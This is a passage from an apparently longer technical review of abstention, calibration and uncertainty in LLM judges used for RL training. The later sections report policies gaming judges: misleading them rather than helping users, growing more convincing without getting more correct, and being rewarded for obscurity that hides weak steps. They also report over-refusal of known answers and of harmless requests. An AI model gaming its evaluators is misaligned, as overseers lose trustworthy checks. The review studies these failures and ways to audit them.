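φ(h) = c × cos(Wh + b),

where c is a constant and W and b are random numbers that training never changes. The raw margin g is a weighted sum of these features, and training does adjust those weights. One more pass over the data then builds the matrix

Σ = [τI + sum over training pairs of p(1 − p) φφᵀ]⁻¹,

where p is the model's preference probability for each training pair and τ is a constant. The uncertainty score and the final margin are

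u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ) and margin = g / u,

where λ sets how strongly unfamiliarity counts. If many training pairs had features like those of the new pair, φᵀΣφ is close to zero and u is close to 1. If few did, u is larger. A close pair of a familiar kind has g near zero and u near 1, so it stays with the preference model.

The extra layer reduced accuracy only slightly. After training on 6,766 human-labelled pairs, the model scored 87.3% on RewardBench, compared with 87.7% for a version with an ordinary final layer.

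For reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues took about 20,000 prompts and sampled four responses to each from a policy that also started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They had the preference model judge all six pairs in both orders and averaged the two results for each pair. When u exceeded a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 picked a winner or declared a tie, and a tie counted as a zero margin in the update. As a control, they sent about the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1. In the table, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 scores are win rates, with AlpacaEval 2.0 adjusted for length, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

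| Escalated pairs | Share | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | – | 24.5% | 22.31% | 7.47 |
| None | 0% | 28.1% | 25.40% | 7.65 |
| Most uncertain | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.28% | 7.65 |
| Most uncertain | 9.0% | 28.9% | 26.34% | 7.63 |
| Most uncertain | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.45% | 7.71 |
| Random | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.70% | 7.71 |
| Random | 9.3% | 27.7% | 25.14% | 7.41 |
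| Random | 17.5% | 28.5% | 25.98% | 7.45 |

Escalating the uncertain pairs beat escalating random pairs at all three rates on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. However, each gap is small, and the study reports neither repeated runs nor error bars. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so sampling error alone is roughly two points on each score.

At the two lower rates, random escalation did worse on Arena-Hard than no escalation, even though DeepSeek-R1 is the more accurate judge. This could be chance, or the large margins of DeepSeek-R1's wins may let a few randomly chosen pairs outweigh the rest of their group. Pairs chosen for uncertainty get the same large margins, so comparing uncertainty-based escalation with no escalation doesn't separate the effect of more accurate verdicts from that of larger margins.

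The stronger judge also takes longer on uncertain pairs. On RewardBench, escalating the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs took 540 seconds, about as long as escalating a random 42.5%, but gave higher accuracy (90.6% against 89.1%). In the largest training run, DeepSeek-R1 judged 21,363 pairs. At the 200 requests a minute available in the benchmark tests, this would take about 1.8 hours, compared with almost ten hours for judging every pair.

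These results support escalation but do not test abstention, because no run dropped the uncertain pairs or set their margins to zero instead of sending them to DeepSeek-R1. Even the run without escalation accounts for uncertainty by dividing each margin by u, which shrinks the margin by 17% at the lowest threshold, u = 1.2. A run that set the margin to zero for the same 18.3% of pairs would show how much of the gain comes from withholding unreliable verdicts and how much from replacing them with better ones.

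### Scoring order flips as ties

The best-replicated experiment on uncertain comparisons trained an image generator, not a language model. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO, generating eight images per prompt. One multimodal model, Qwen3-VL-8B, judged the images throughout, and only the method of turning its answers into rewards changed. Three of the methods compare images in pairs:

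- **One order.** The judge sees each of the 28 pairs once. A win earns 1 point and a tie one half.
- **Two-order votes.** The judge sees each pair in both orders. An image earns 1 point if it wins both times, and each image earns one half if the answers disagree.
- **Summed log-odds.** The judge also sees each pair in both orders, but the trainer adds the two log-odds and gives the full point to the image that the sum favors. The researchers call this method Swap-Pair.

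The win rate in the table is the share of 1,200 prompts on which HPSv2.1, a separate model of human image preferences, scores the trained generator's image above the original generator's. The 200-step results are averages over 16 training runs, and the 600-step results are averages over eight other runs.

| Reward | Judge calls per group | Seconds per step | Win rate, 200 steps | Win rate, 600 steps |
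|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 28 | 61.5 | 62.6% | 68.1% |
| Two-order votes | 56 | 81.2 | 63.2% | 69.9% |
| Summed log-odds | 56 | 81.2 | 66.4% | 74.3% |

Two-order votes and summed log-odds use the same 56 answers. When both answers for a pair favor the same image, their sum does too, so the two methods give the same reward. They differ only when the answers disagree. Two-order voting then scores the pair as a tie, while summed log-odds still picks a winner. Comparing the two methods therefore comes close to isolating the effect of abstaining when the judge's preference flips with the order of the images.

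The results weakly favor not abstaining, but they are inconclusive. After 200 steps, summed log-odds led two-order votes by 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +6.9. The lead was 2.6 points (−0.4 to +5.6) with eight more runs of each, and 4.4 points (−1.2 to +9.9) after 600 steps. On 992 new prompts, the lead was distinguishable from zero when scored by PickScore, a different preference model (1.8 points, +0.2 to +3.4), but not when scored by HPSv2.1. Five human raters compared the two generators' images on 300 prompts and chose the summed log-odds version 53.1% of the time, with an interval (49.4% to 56.9%) that includes 50%.

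Asking in both orders and scoring flips as ties showed almost no benefit over asking once. The study gives no interval for the 0.6-point difference, but the spread between runs implies a standard error of about 1.8 points. Asking in both orders also required twice as many judge calls and a third more time per step. Once the trainer has both answers, summing the log-odds takes no more judge calls or time.

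The judge's verdict often flipped when the two images swapped places. On a separate set of images that people had ranked in the top three for their prompt, it flipped on 45% of pairs. Those pairs are unusually close, and two other figures suggest a lower rate in training. With one order, the first image won 62.5% of the time, which is possible only if at least 25% of pairs would flip. At the start of training, the one-order verdict matched the summed verdict on 85% of pairs. When the two orders disagree, a single order should match the sum about half the time, so roughly 30% of pairs flipped.

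Another test in the study suggests that flipped pairs contain some information, but less than pairs on which both orders agree. On 729 pairs from MJ-Bench, a benchmark of human image preferences, the judge picked the preferred image 86.6% of the time when it came first and 45.1% when it came second. Summing the log-odds from both orders gave the right answer on 70.1% of pairs. If nearly all flips favor the first position, about 42% of the pairs flipped. The sum would then be right on about 60% of the flipped pairs and 77% of the others.

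From these figures, the ratio of mean to standard deviation introduced earlier is 0.33 for one order, 0.46 for scoring flips as ties and 0.44 for the sum. As a rough prediction, both two-order methods should therefore beat one order and perform about equally well. In the training runs, scoring flips as ties did about as well as one order and the sum did better, but the intervals are too wide to rule out the predicted pattern. MJ-Bench pairs may also differ from pairs in a training group.

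The advantage of summing is much clearer when the judge only chooses the best of eight images. The trainer's reward based on summed log-odds recovered 62.7% of the largest possible HPSv2.1 gain, compared with 56.1% for two-order votes, and the interval for the difference excludes zero. In a related test, two-order votes left images tied for first place in 23.4% of groups. Such ties make it harder to pick the single best image, but a policy update can reward all the tied images.

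The benefit of judging each pair in both orders also depends on the judge. With UnifiedReward, which has a much smaller position bias, the win rate was 60.7% when the log-odds from both orders were summed and 58.5% when only one order was used. The interval for the difference runs from −3.5 to +7.9 points.

Win rates for runs with the same reward had a standard deviation of about five points, so studies that train each version once may give misleading comparisons. In the first three runs, summed log-odds led by 1.1 points over a reward in which the judge saw all eight images together. Over 16 runs, the lead was 11.4 points. Language-model training may vary less, but the text studies in this section rarely measure the variation.

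Some of the results may also not carry over to text because a text judge may reason before it answers. Qwen3-VL-8B answered immediately, so its log-odds showed how strongly it preferred each image. If a judge reasons first and then contradicts itself when the responses are swapped, the sum of its two extreme log-odds may be a poor guide to which response is better, and recording a tie would lose less information.

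### Removing verdicts that form a cycle

A judge can also contradict itself across pairs, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Judge*, remove such preference cycles before each policy update. They draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each pair, with no arrow for a tie, and delete the fewest arrows needed to break every cycle. Each response's reward is then its remaining wins minus losses. Deleting a verdict therefore has the same effect as entering a zero margin, but the method deletes verdicts because they are inconsistent with others, not because the judge has low confidence in them.

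Suppose A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. Every cycle in this group includes D's win over A, so the method deletes that verdict.

| Response | All verdicts | After deleting "D beats A" |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +2 |
| B | +1 | +1 |
| C | −1 | −1 |
| D | −1 | −2 |

The deletion is sensible here because the other five verdicts all fit the order A, B, C, D. It is arbitrary when A, B and C form a cycle and all three beat D, because deleting any one of the three verdicts in the cycle breaks it. If the method deletes "C beats A", the rewards for A, B, C and D change from +1, +1, +1 and −3 to +2, +1, 0 and −3. A then gets a higher reward than C, although the full set of verdicts gave no overall reason to prefer it.

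Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 user queries, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. In one test, they kept the judge and its prompt fixed and changed only how they handled cycles. The scores are from Arena-Hard 2.0, where Qwen3-14B scored 49.0 before training.

| Treatment of cycles | Score |
|---|---|
| Keep every verdict | 51.2 |
| Break cycles at random | 51.6 |
| Reverse the conflicting verdicts | 51.0 |
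| Delete the smallest set | 52.7 |

Of the text experiments, this one comes closest to testing abstention. If the differences are real, withholding a suspect verdict works better than reversing it, which is the opposite of what Cho and colleagues found on fixed preference datasets. But each score is the highest from any training step in either of two runs. Using the maximum favors methods whose scores fluctuate more, and two runs are too few to measure the fluctuation.

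The gain also seems large given how few groups the method changes. With the same prompt, the judge produced a cycle in 6.3% of the four-response groups in a benchmark. If cycles are about as common in training, the method raised the improvement over the starting model from 2.2 to 3.7 points by changing the reward in about one group in sixteen. Cycles may be more common in training, however, because the responses all come from one policy and are closer in quality. Larger groups are also more likely to contain a cycle.

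Deletion also improved Arena-Hard scores in other comparisons, though by less. The score rose by 0.6 to 1.5 points with all four judge prompts tested. With Qwen3-8B and a different optimiser, deletion raised the score from 51.8 to 52.3 but lowered the score on a writing benchmark from 8.373 to 8.322.

A judge with few cycles is not necessarily accurate. Of the four prompts, the most accurate (85.7%) had the most cycles (6.7%), and the least accurate (76.8%) had the fewest (2.3%). This may be because some prompts produce more ties. A tie counts as an error in the accuracy test but cannot be part of a cycle, so a judge that tied every pair would have no cycles.

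### Leaving out pairs of unequal length

A trainer can also exclude pairs where a known bias is likely, however confident the judge is. Language-model judges often favor longer responses, so in *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ignore any comparison in which the winner's length differs from the loser's by 20% or more. For the remaining pairs, they multiply the winner's reward by the ratio of the loser's length to the winner's, which gives shorter winners more credit.

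Qwen3-8B was both policy and judge in their experiment. It wrote four responses to each prompt and judged each pair four times, twice in each order. Its summaries stayed at about 600 tokens with the length rules, but without them the average length rose past 1,000 within a few dozen steps. The study removed both rules together and reports no win rates for that run, so the effect of excluding pairs remains unknown.

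Excluding a comparison also gives both responses zero instead of half a point, because the formula always divides a response's wins by the same total number of judgements. If three responses have 600, 620 and 640 tokens and a fourth has 1,000, all three comparisons with the long response are excluded and its reward is zero, as if it had lost each time. GRPO then makes it less probable. The rule therefore penalises unusual lengths directly, and that penalty alone could keep the summaries short.

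Ou and colleagues also tested position swaps. When the judge saw each pair in only one order, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate fell from 59.90% to 54.01%, and the judge developed a preference for the second response during training. Training could reinforce this preference because the judge was also rewarded for agreeing with the group's overall ranking, which came from its own verdicts. The drop may therefore overstate the value of swapping for an ordinary reward judge, which is fixed and has no such feedback.

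### Shrinking the advantage of uncertain responses

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, keep every response but reduce the weight of those with uncertain rewards. Their reward model scores responses singly. It predicts a range of possible scores for each response, takes the median as the reward, and uses labelled data to calibrate the width of the range. The method then treats the width as measurement noise. If σ² is the variance of the rewards in a group and n_i² is the noise variance of response i, the estimated variance of the true rewards is

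s² = σ² − average of the n_i²,

or a tiny positive number if the result is negative. The advantage is

A_i = [s² / (s² + n_i²)] × (r_i − group mean) / s.

The factor in square brackets is close to 1 for a reliable score and close to 0 for a noisy one. If the noise is the same for every response, the formula reduces to GRPO's advantage multiplied by s/σ. (Pan and colleagues describe this case as standard GRPO and omit s/σ.) A group whose rewards differ mostly because of noise therefore has less influence, which avoids GRPO's problem of magnifying small, unreliable differences.

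The method handles a single unreliable score less well. In the study's example, a user asks for a brief tip, and the reward model gives 20 points to a padded response and 8 to a good one. The good response scores below the group's mean of 9, so GRPO makes it less probable. The table gives the other two responses rewards of 5 and 3, which closely match the study's figures, and assumes a noise standard deviation of 10 for the padded response and 1 for the other three.

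| Response | Reward | GRPO advantage | Uncertainty-weighted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 20 | +1.67 | +0.39 |
| Good | 8 | −0.15 | −0.22 |
| Third | 5 | −0.61 | −0.90 |
| Fourth | 3 | −0.91 | −1.35 |

The weighting removes most of the push toward the padded response, but the good response's advantage is still negative, and slightly more so than before, because the formula subtracts the ordinary group mean, which the unreliable score has raised. Abstaining on pairs would solve this problem. If the trainer set the margin to zero in the three comparisons with the padded response, the good response would have only its leads of 3 and 5 points over the others, and its leave-one-out advantage would be positive.

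The formula also seems to overestimate the noise. It divides the full width of the range by z, the number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution to the edge of the range. The full width is 2z standard deviations, so the calculated noise variance is four times too large.

Pan and colleagues report no reinforcement learning results, although their abstract mentions better alignment and less reward hacking. Their experiments give useful evidence about the uncertainty estimate, but they test only whether the width of the range identifies reliable scores, not how the weighted advantages affect a policy. On HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses, the mean squared error was 0.387 on the half with the narrowest ranges, compared with 0.611 for a standard model on random halves.

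### Keeping only the ranking

Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (*GOPO*; Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses only the order of the rewards in a group, not the distances between them. It gives the best response an advantage of +2, the worst −2, and the others evenly spaced values in between. With eight responses, neighbours in the ranking differ by 4/7, or about 0.57, whether their rewards differ by 0.01 or by 5. Choi, Saha and colleagues reason that because developers train reward models on comparisons, the order of the scores should be more reliable than the distances between them.

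The method keeps a verdict on every pair, including near-ties that an abstaining judge would leave undecided. It resembles GRPO with an ordinary pairwise judge that decides every pair consistently, because the win shares are then evenly spaced, like the method's rank-based advantages. For four responses, these advantages are ±2 and ±0.67, about 1.5 times as large as GRPO's.

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on summaries, chat and instruction following, with eight responses per prompt. GPT-5 compared the resulting policies with GRPO policies at the same stage of training. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the rank-based policy won 57% of comparisons on summaries and 53% on chat, averaged over eight stages and three sampling temperatures. Across all models and settings for these two tasks, its win rate ranged from 46% to 62%. The rank-based policy also reached GRPO's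 best validation reward in roughly half the steps.

Larger updates may explain part of this lead. With eight responses, the average squared advantage is 1.71 under the ranking method and 1 under GRPO, so the ranking method's advantages are typically 1.31 times as large. This increases the reward's weight relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the rank-based policies did move away faster. Multiplying GRPO's advantages by 1.31 would separate the effect of the ranking from that of the scale.

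The result is still a reason not to treat reward gaps as confidence. If the gaps had been a good guide to how much weight each comparison should get, discarding them should have made the results worse. The result does not show that a calibrated judge should decide near-ties, because nobody calibrated these reward models and no run left a pair undecided.

### A text experiment on abstention alone

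None of these text experiments holds the judge fixed and varies only the treatment of its uncertain verdicts. Xu and colleagues add a second judge, Liu and colleagues select verdicts by their place in a cycle, and Ou and colleagues train the judge along with the policy. Such an experiment would be simple to design and may exist elsewhere.

Every run would start from the same policy and query the same judge about every pair in both orders, so the number of judge calls would not vary. The runs would differ only in the value they enter for an uncertain pair, for example one on which the two orders disagree:

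- the sign of the summed log-odds, so that the judge always decides
- zero, so that it abstains
- 2p − 1, where p is the calibrated preference probability
- the verdict of a stronger judge

As a control, another run should enter zero for the same number of randomly chosen pairs. If abstaining on uncertain pairs did no better, its effect would come from having fewer verdicts, not from which verdicts were withheld.

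The main comparison should use leave-one-out advantages, with GRPO as a second test, because GRPO would magnify the few verdicts left after abstention. Abstaining also makes the average update smaller, which can look like a benefit if the original learning rate was too high. Tuning the learning rate separately for each treatment would control for this.

The results should include coverage, overall and by topic. Zarei and colleagues point out that a judge answering "Equal" in both orders for every pair would have perfect order consistency without ever naming a winner. They therefore report winner coverage, the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the same response in both orders. A different judge, and preferably people too, should compare the final policies.

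The main obstacle is the number of training runs needed. Suppose the true difference between abstaining and deciding is three points, about the size of the lead in the image experiment. If runs vary with a standard deviation of five points, as they did there, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level takes about 44 runs of each treatment. With a standard deviation of two points, seven would be enough. A small policy and short training runs would make either number more practical, and a few repeated runs of the ordinary method would show how much results vary and therefore how many runs are needed.

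## What happens when the policy adapts to the judge

In online reinforcement learning, the policy changes with every update, while the judge and its abstention threshold usually stay fixed. The policy's responses drift toward whatever the judge rewards and away from the responses the developers used to choose the threshold.

### Why the guarantee expires

The guarantees for abstention thresholds hold only if the new pairs are exchangeable with the calibration pairs. Both can come from the same policy before training, but after an update the new pairs come from a different policy, even if the prompts and the judge stay the same.

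Suppose a judge's accepted verdicts are wrong 5% of the time on ordinary pairs, and 60% of the time when one response has a feature that the judge overrates. If 5% of the accepted calibration pairs have the feature, the error rate is 7.75%, which meets a 10% target. If training spreads the feature to 40% of accepted pairs, the error rate rises to 27%, even though the judge is as accurate as before on each kind of pair.

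Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, make the same point about models that keep learning after release: an update replaces the distribution on which the earlier test was calibrated. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), a control theory paper, reuses a threshold for the next policy by adding an allowance for how differently that policy can behave.

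*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) caps how much more probable a response may become than it was under a trusted policy. With a cap of 1.5 times, a pair of independent samples can become at most 2.25 times as probable, so accepted errors that made up 5% of all pairs can grow to at most 11.25%. But for a 300-token response, this cap allows token probabilities to rise by an average of only 0.14%, which useful training would probably exceed.

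Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, measured how often abstention thresholds fail on unfamiliar inputs. Their models chose from a list of options, such as the topic of a news story, and abstained when a risk score was too high. The researchers used the sequential test described earlier to set thresholds for a 10% error target, with a 10% chance of missing it. They then changed the subject matter, the option lists and the frequency of each answer. Thresholds on a learned risk score missed the target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, while thresholds on the model's top probability missed it in 5 to 15. If the guarantee still held, about three misses would be expected. A better confidence score limits the damage from a shift, but the inputs in this experiment were not optimised to exploit the model's errors, as a policy's responses are in training.

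### Errors that abstention leaves in place

Abstention removes only verdicts in which the judge has little confidence, so confident errors remain and training can amplify them.

Abstaining on some pairs can give a confident error on other pairs more weight. Suppose the judge confidently but wrongly prefers one response to the other three in its group. If it also ranks the other three consistently, the overrated response has a GRPO advantage of +1.34. If it instead abstains on the pairs among those three and the trainer scores them as ties, the advantage rises to +1.73, because the error is then the only source of differences between the responses' scores.

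In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 policies on a judge's verdicts about their answers to grade-school math problems, with the policies' reasoning suppressed. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers that training produced, so agreement between judges would not have reliably filtered them out.

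A policy's errors may also become harder to detect as the policy improves. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, had GPT-4o-mini check mathematics answers from models of different sizes. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with half a billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. On harder problems, stronger checkers reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from 42% to between 5% and 9%. One of these checkers rejected 46% of the answers, but 39% of all answers were wrong, so most of its rejections were justified.

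Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compared twelve pairings of judge and policy. The better a judge separated right answers from wrong ones, the less deeply the policy exploited it, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The depth of exploitation correlated more weakly with the gap in ability between judge and policy (−0.30), but twelve pairings are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

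### The incentive to be impossible to judge

An abstention rule can itself reward bad responses. The argument below is a derivation from the reward formulas, not an experimental result.

Suppose each response in an abstained pair gets a reward of one half, as in a tie. A response that would win 30% of its comparisons has an expected reward of 0.3. If it is so obscure that the judge always abstains, its reward is 0.5, a gain of 0.2. A response that would win 70% loses 0.2 if the judge always abstains. In general, a response that would win a share w of its comparisons gains 1/2 − w from abstention. Because win shares within a group average one half, some responses are usually below one half and would gain from abstention, however good the policy becomes.

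A response does even better if the judge abstains only on comparisons that the response would lose. For example, the policy might put the response's weak step in a passage that the judge cannot check. The table shows the change in expected reward for responses that would win 30% and 70% of their comparisons.

| Treatment of an abstained pair | All pairs abstained: 30% | All pairs abstained: 70% | Only losses abstained: 30% | Only losses abstained: 70% |
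|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay one half | +0.20 | −0.20 | +0.35 | +0.15 |
| Pay 0.2 | −0.10 | −0.50 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| Drop the pair | no reward | no reward | +0.70 | +0.30 |
| Escalate to an accurate judge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The last row assumes that the first judge's win shares were also accurate.)

Dropping pairs gives the strongest incentive to hide losses, because the reward then depends only on the remaining wins. If every comparison is dropped, there is no reward and the trainer would normally set the advantage to zero, which also helps a response that would have scored below average.

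Scoring abstentions below one half reduces the incentive for obscure responses, but it also lowers the score of the other response in the pair. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D, and D is impossible to judge. If each response scores one half for an abstention, D's GRPO advantage rises from −1.34 to 0, while C's falls from −0.45 to −1.41 because C loses its only win, over D. If each scores 0.2, D's reward is 0.2 and C's is 0.07. Even a score of zero only makes their rewards equal. Penalising D alone would fix this, but an abstention on a pair doesn't show which response caused it.

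Escalation removes the incentive to provoke abstentions only if the stronger judge reaches a verdict. If it abstains on a quarter of the escalated pairs and those abstentions earn a reward of one half, a response with a 30% chance of winning still gains 0.05 in expected reward. Escalation also favors responses that the first judge confidently overrates, since their comparisons never reach the stronger judge.

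The policy can learn to be obscure only if its sampled responses differ in how easy they are to judge. Once all its responses to a prompt are impossible to judge, every advantage is zero and the reward no longer favors clear answers. An occasional clear response would not restore the training signal, because it would be compared only with obscure ones.

### Reasoning judges in training

Judges that reason before answering do better on benchmarks. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues tested whether they also train better policies. The open model gpt-oss-120b, their "gold-standard" judge, labelled the data used to train smaller judges and scored the policies that those judges trained. The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The policies had four to eight billion parameters and trained for up to 1,200 steps, mostly on scores for single responses.

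Most policies trained with judges that answered directly eventually received the highest possible reward from their own judge, but their scores from the gold-standard judge rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but neither the largest judge nor a penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented the fall. With reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores kept rising, and rose fastest after 700 to 1,000 steps.

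The researchers read more than 100 outputs from one of the best-scoring policies and found that it consistently misled its judges instead of helping the user. Rewriting the gold-standard judge's instructions did not stop this. Switching to a different judge model did not reveal the problem either, since the same policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge.

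A judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge before policy training did not reliably predict these outcomes. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter direct judge scored 87.8 and the four-billion-parameter reasoning judge 85.9, yet only policies trained with the reasoning judge kept improving according to the gold-standard judge. Another four-billion-parameter judge, trained without examples of the gold-standard judge's reasoning, scored 85.1, and its policies' gold-standard scores stayed low. One possible reason is that a small judge trained on the gold-standard judge's reasoning also picks up its weaknesses, so responses that fool the small judge also fool the gold-standard judge.

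A smaller test with pairwise judges gave the same pattern. The direct judge matched 90.0% of the gold-standard labels and the reasoning judge matched 94.8%. Only the policy trained with the reasoning judge scored well with the gold-standard judge, and it did so by misleading that judge. The pairwise judges had to pick a winner for every pair. Abstention would have helped only if they were unsure about the misleading responses, which the study did not measure.

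### What a policy inherits from its judge

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studies which of a judge's errors spread to new questions. In 814 runs, Yue and Vance trained policies with seven or eight billion parameters on short factual questions. The judges graded single answers instead of comparing pairs, and the policy, rather than the judge, could abstain by answering "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know".

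A judge's errors about individual answers mostly affected only the questions on which they occurred. On training questions, the judge used to train a policy accepted that policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. Errors about a kind of question spread much further, to other questions of the same kind. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered twelve training questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and a strict judge rejected eleven of the answers. After training, the model answered "I don't know" when asked about 98% of the other former-state capitals it had known.

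To test the cause, Yue and Vance used a grader that copied a more lenient judge's verdicts except on the twelve answers. The policy refused 5% of the new capitals it knew when the grader accepted all twelve, and 90% when the grader rejected them. The policy had not forgotten the answers, since models trained by strict judges gave about 95% of the refused capitals correctly when the researchers blocked "I don't know".

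The losses came from making the judges strict. At its default threshold, a judge accepted so many wrong answers that the policy rarely learned to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers, which meant requiring a confidence of at least 97%. They also tried keeping the default threshold and giving "I don't know" a reward of 0.85. GRPO normally divides by the standard deviation, which would largely cancel the change in reward, so these runs omitted that step.

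| Policy | Method | "I don't know" | Wrong | Right | Known former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Higher payment | 17% | 33% | 50% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stricter threshold | 63% | 4% | 33% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Higher payment | 5% | 26% | 69% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stricter threshold | 61% | 3% | 36% | 98% |

Yue and Vance conclude that a judge of this size must be strict to teach abstention, because a lenient one keeps rewarding wrong answers however large the reward for "I don't know". Whether a stricter threshold or a higher reward for "I don't know" works better depends on how bad an error is. With 1 point for a right answer and 0.5 for "I don't know", the stricter threshold scores 64.5 against 58.5 out of 100 for Qwen, but the higher reward scores 71.5 against 66.5 for Llama. The study tested only one higher reward, so an intermediate setting might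 do better than either, and it used only one or two runs per combination.

A strict single-answer judge gives zero reward when it is uncertain, which trains the policy to avoid that kind of question. A pairwise judge that abstains with a zero margin doesn't have this effect, but it also provides no feedback where it abstains. The policy could still learn to avoid a topic if abstentions are penalized and cluster on that topic. The study didn't test this, and its findings come from short factual answers, not open-ended writing.

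### Confident misses in safety training

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, studied Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability that a response is harmful. When Jev's confidence is below 93%, a stronger judge can decide instead. Of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, Jev judged 30 safe with at least 93% confidence, so they would never reach the stronger judge. It never judged a safe response harmful with that much confidence. Raising the threshold to 99% reduced the confident misses from 11.2% of the harmful responses to 1.9%, but sent 63% of all responses to the stronger judge.

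The study measured both how much harm Jev confidently passed and what share of all remaining harm this made up, because the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose that before training, 10% of all responses are harmful, and 1.5% of all responses are harmful ones that the judge confidently passes. If training lowers these figures to 2% and 0.5%, the judge confidently passes a third as much harm as before, but this harm now makes up 25% of the total instead of 15%.

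The result was similar when the reward was one minus the probability of harm. According to labels from Qwen3Guard, a separate safety model, the amount of confidently passed harm fell in all 11 runs with Jev, significantly in seven, while its share usually rose. With a binary reward, which was 1 if the probability of harm was below 50% and 0 otherwise, the amount rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. A standard test of resistance to harmful requests would not have shown this increase, because the attack success rate fell from 28.7% before training to about 16.5% after training with the binary reward.

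The probability reward also gave the policy more to learn from. On harmful prompts, all eight rewards were equal in 92% of groups with the binary reward, compared with 70–75% with probabilities. Probabilities distinguish a response with a 2% chance of harm from one with a 40% chance, while the binary reward treats both as safe. GRPO magnifies small differences in reward, which helps when they are informative.

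Escalating uncertain responses to GPT-4o-mini did not clearly improve safety over using Jev's probabilities throughout. It also made the Llama policy refuse more borderline but harmless requests, 50% and 39% in the two runs, compared with 26% and 16% without escalation.

### Recalibrating on fresh responses

Developers can restore a threshold's guarantee for a snapshot of the policy by pausing training, sampling new pairs, having people label them and rerunning the threshold test. The guarantee weakens again as training continues. Repeating the test also raises the chance that at least one threshold misses its target. With ten independent recalibrations, each with a 10% chance of missing, that chance is 65%. To keep it below 10%, each test can have only a 1% chance of missing. With a 10% error target and no observed errors, that takes 44 accepted pairs per test instead of 22.

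Khosravi and Huo's method updates its evidence after every output instead of at fixed intervals. For each candidate threshold, it keeps a running number that starts at 1. With a 10% error target and a bet size of 0.5, each right output the threshold accepts multiplies the number by 1.05, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.55. If only one threshold is tested, it qualifies when its number reaches 10, which takes 48 right outputs if none are wrong. If the true error rate stays above 10%, the chance of ever reaching 10 is at most 10%, no matter how often one checks. The full method tests 15 thresholds, so it requires a number higher than 10.

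A threshold can become unsafe after it qualifies, so the guarantee also needs a limit on how fast the threshold's error rate changes. In five training runs totaling 10,300 rounds, the method was the only one of ten that both met its guarantee and kept releasing outputs. Each output in these runs was checked automatically, but with open-ended writing, people would have to label comparisons throughout training.

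### Auditing and tracking coverage

Labelling only the pairs on which the judge abstains cannot reveal its confident errors. Rajput and colleagues show how many errors a checker can miss in a system that retrained a small model on corrections to the answers the checker had rejected. The error rate of the delivered answers stayed near 3% when measured by the checker but ranged from 14% to 32% when measured against the answer key. The result comes from one training run, but the gap between the two rates is too large to be sampling error. A random audit of just 100 accepted verdicts would have exposed it, since an error rate of 14% has a standard error of about 3.5 points at that sample size.

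The auditor must not make the same errors as the judge, and a stronger language model may not be independent enough. Lee and colleagues had two people label 200 responses from late in training and found ten harmful ones that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o-mini caught none of these, and two frontier models caught only one. Automated audits can also overcount harmful responses. Qwen3Guard flagged some of the responses that Jev had confidently passed, but people judged only 13.3% of those flagged to be harmful. The two annotators often disagreed, so a useful audit needs clear guidelines and several labels per response.

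Audits should also sample by topic. In Yue and Vance's experiments, policies trained by strict judges withheld answers they knew on 25.5 of every 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies whose grader rejected answers at random. These similar totals hid the fact that the strict judges had removed most answers in one category. A majority vote of five judges had the same effect because the judges were uncertain about the same kinds of question. Yue and Vance recommend counting the judge's rejections by kind of question before training, and the policy's refusals by kind afterwards.

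Developers training a policy against a pairwise judge can track the judge's abstention rate for each topic. A rising rate could mean that the responses are becoming equally good, or that they are becoming harder to judge. Showing people a sample of the pairs on which the judge abstained would distinguish the two. A falling rate can also be a bad sign, because the policy may have found responses that the judge is confidently wrong about.

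### Updating the judge

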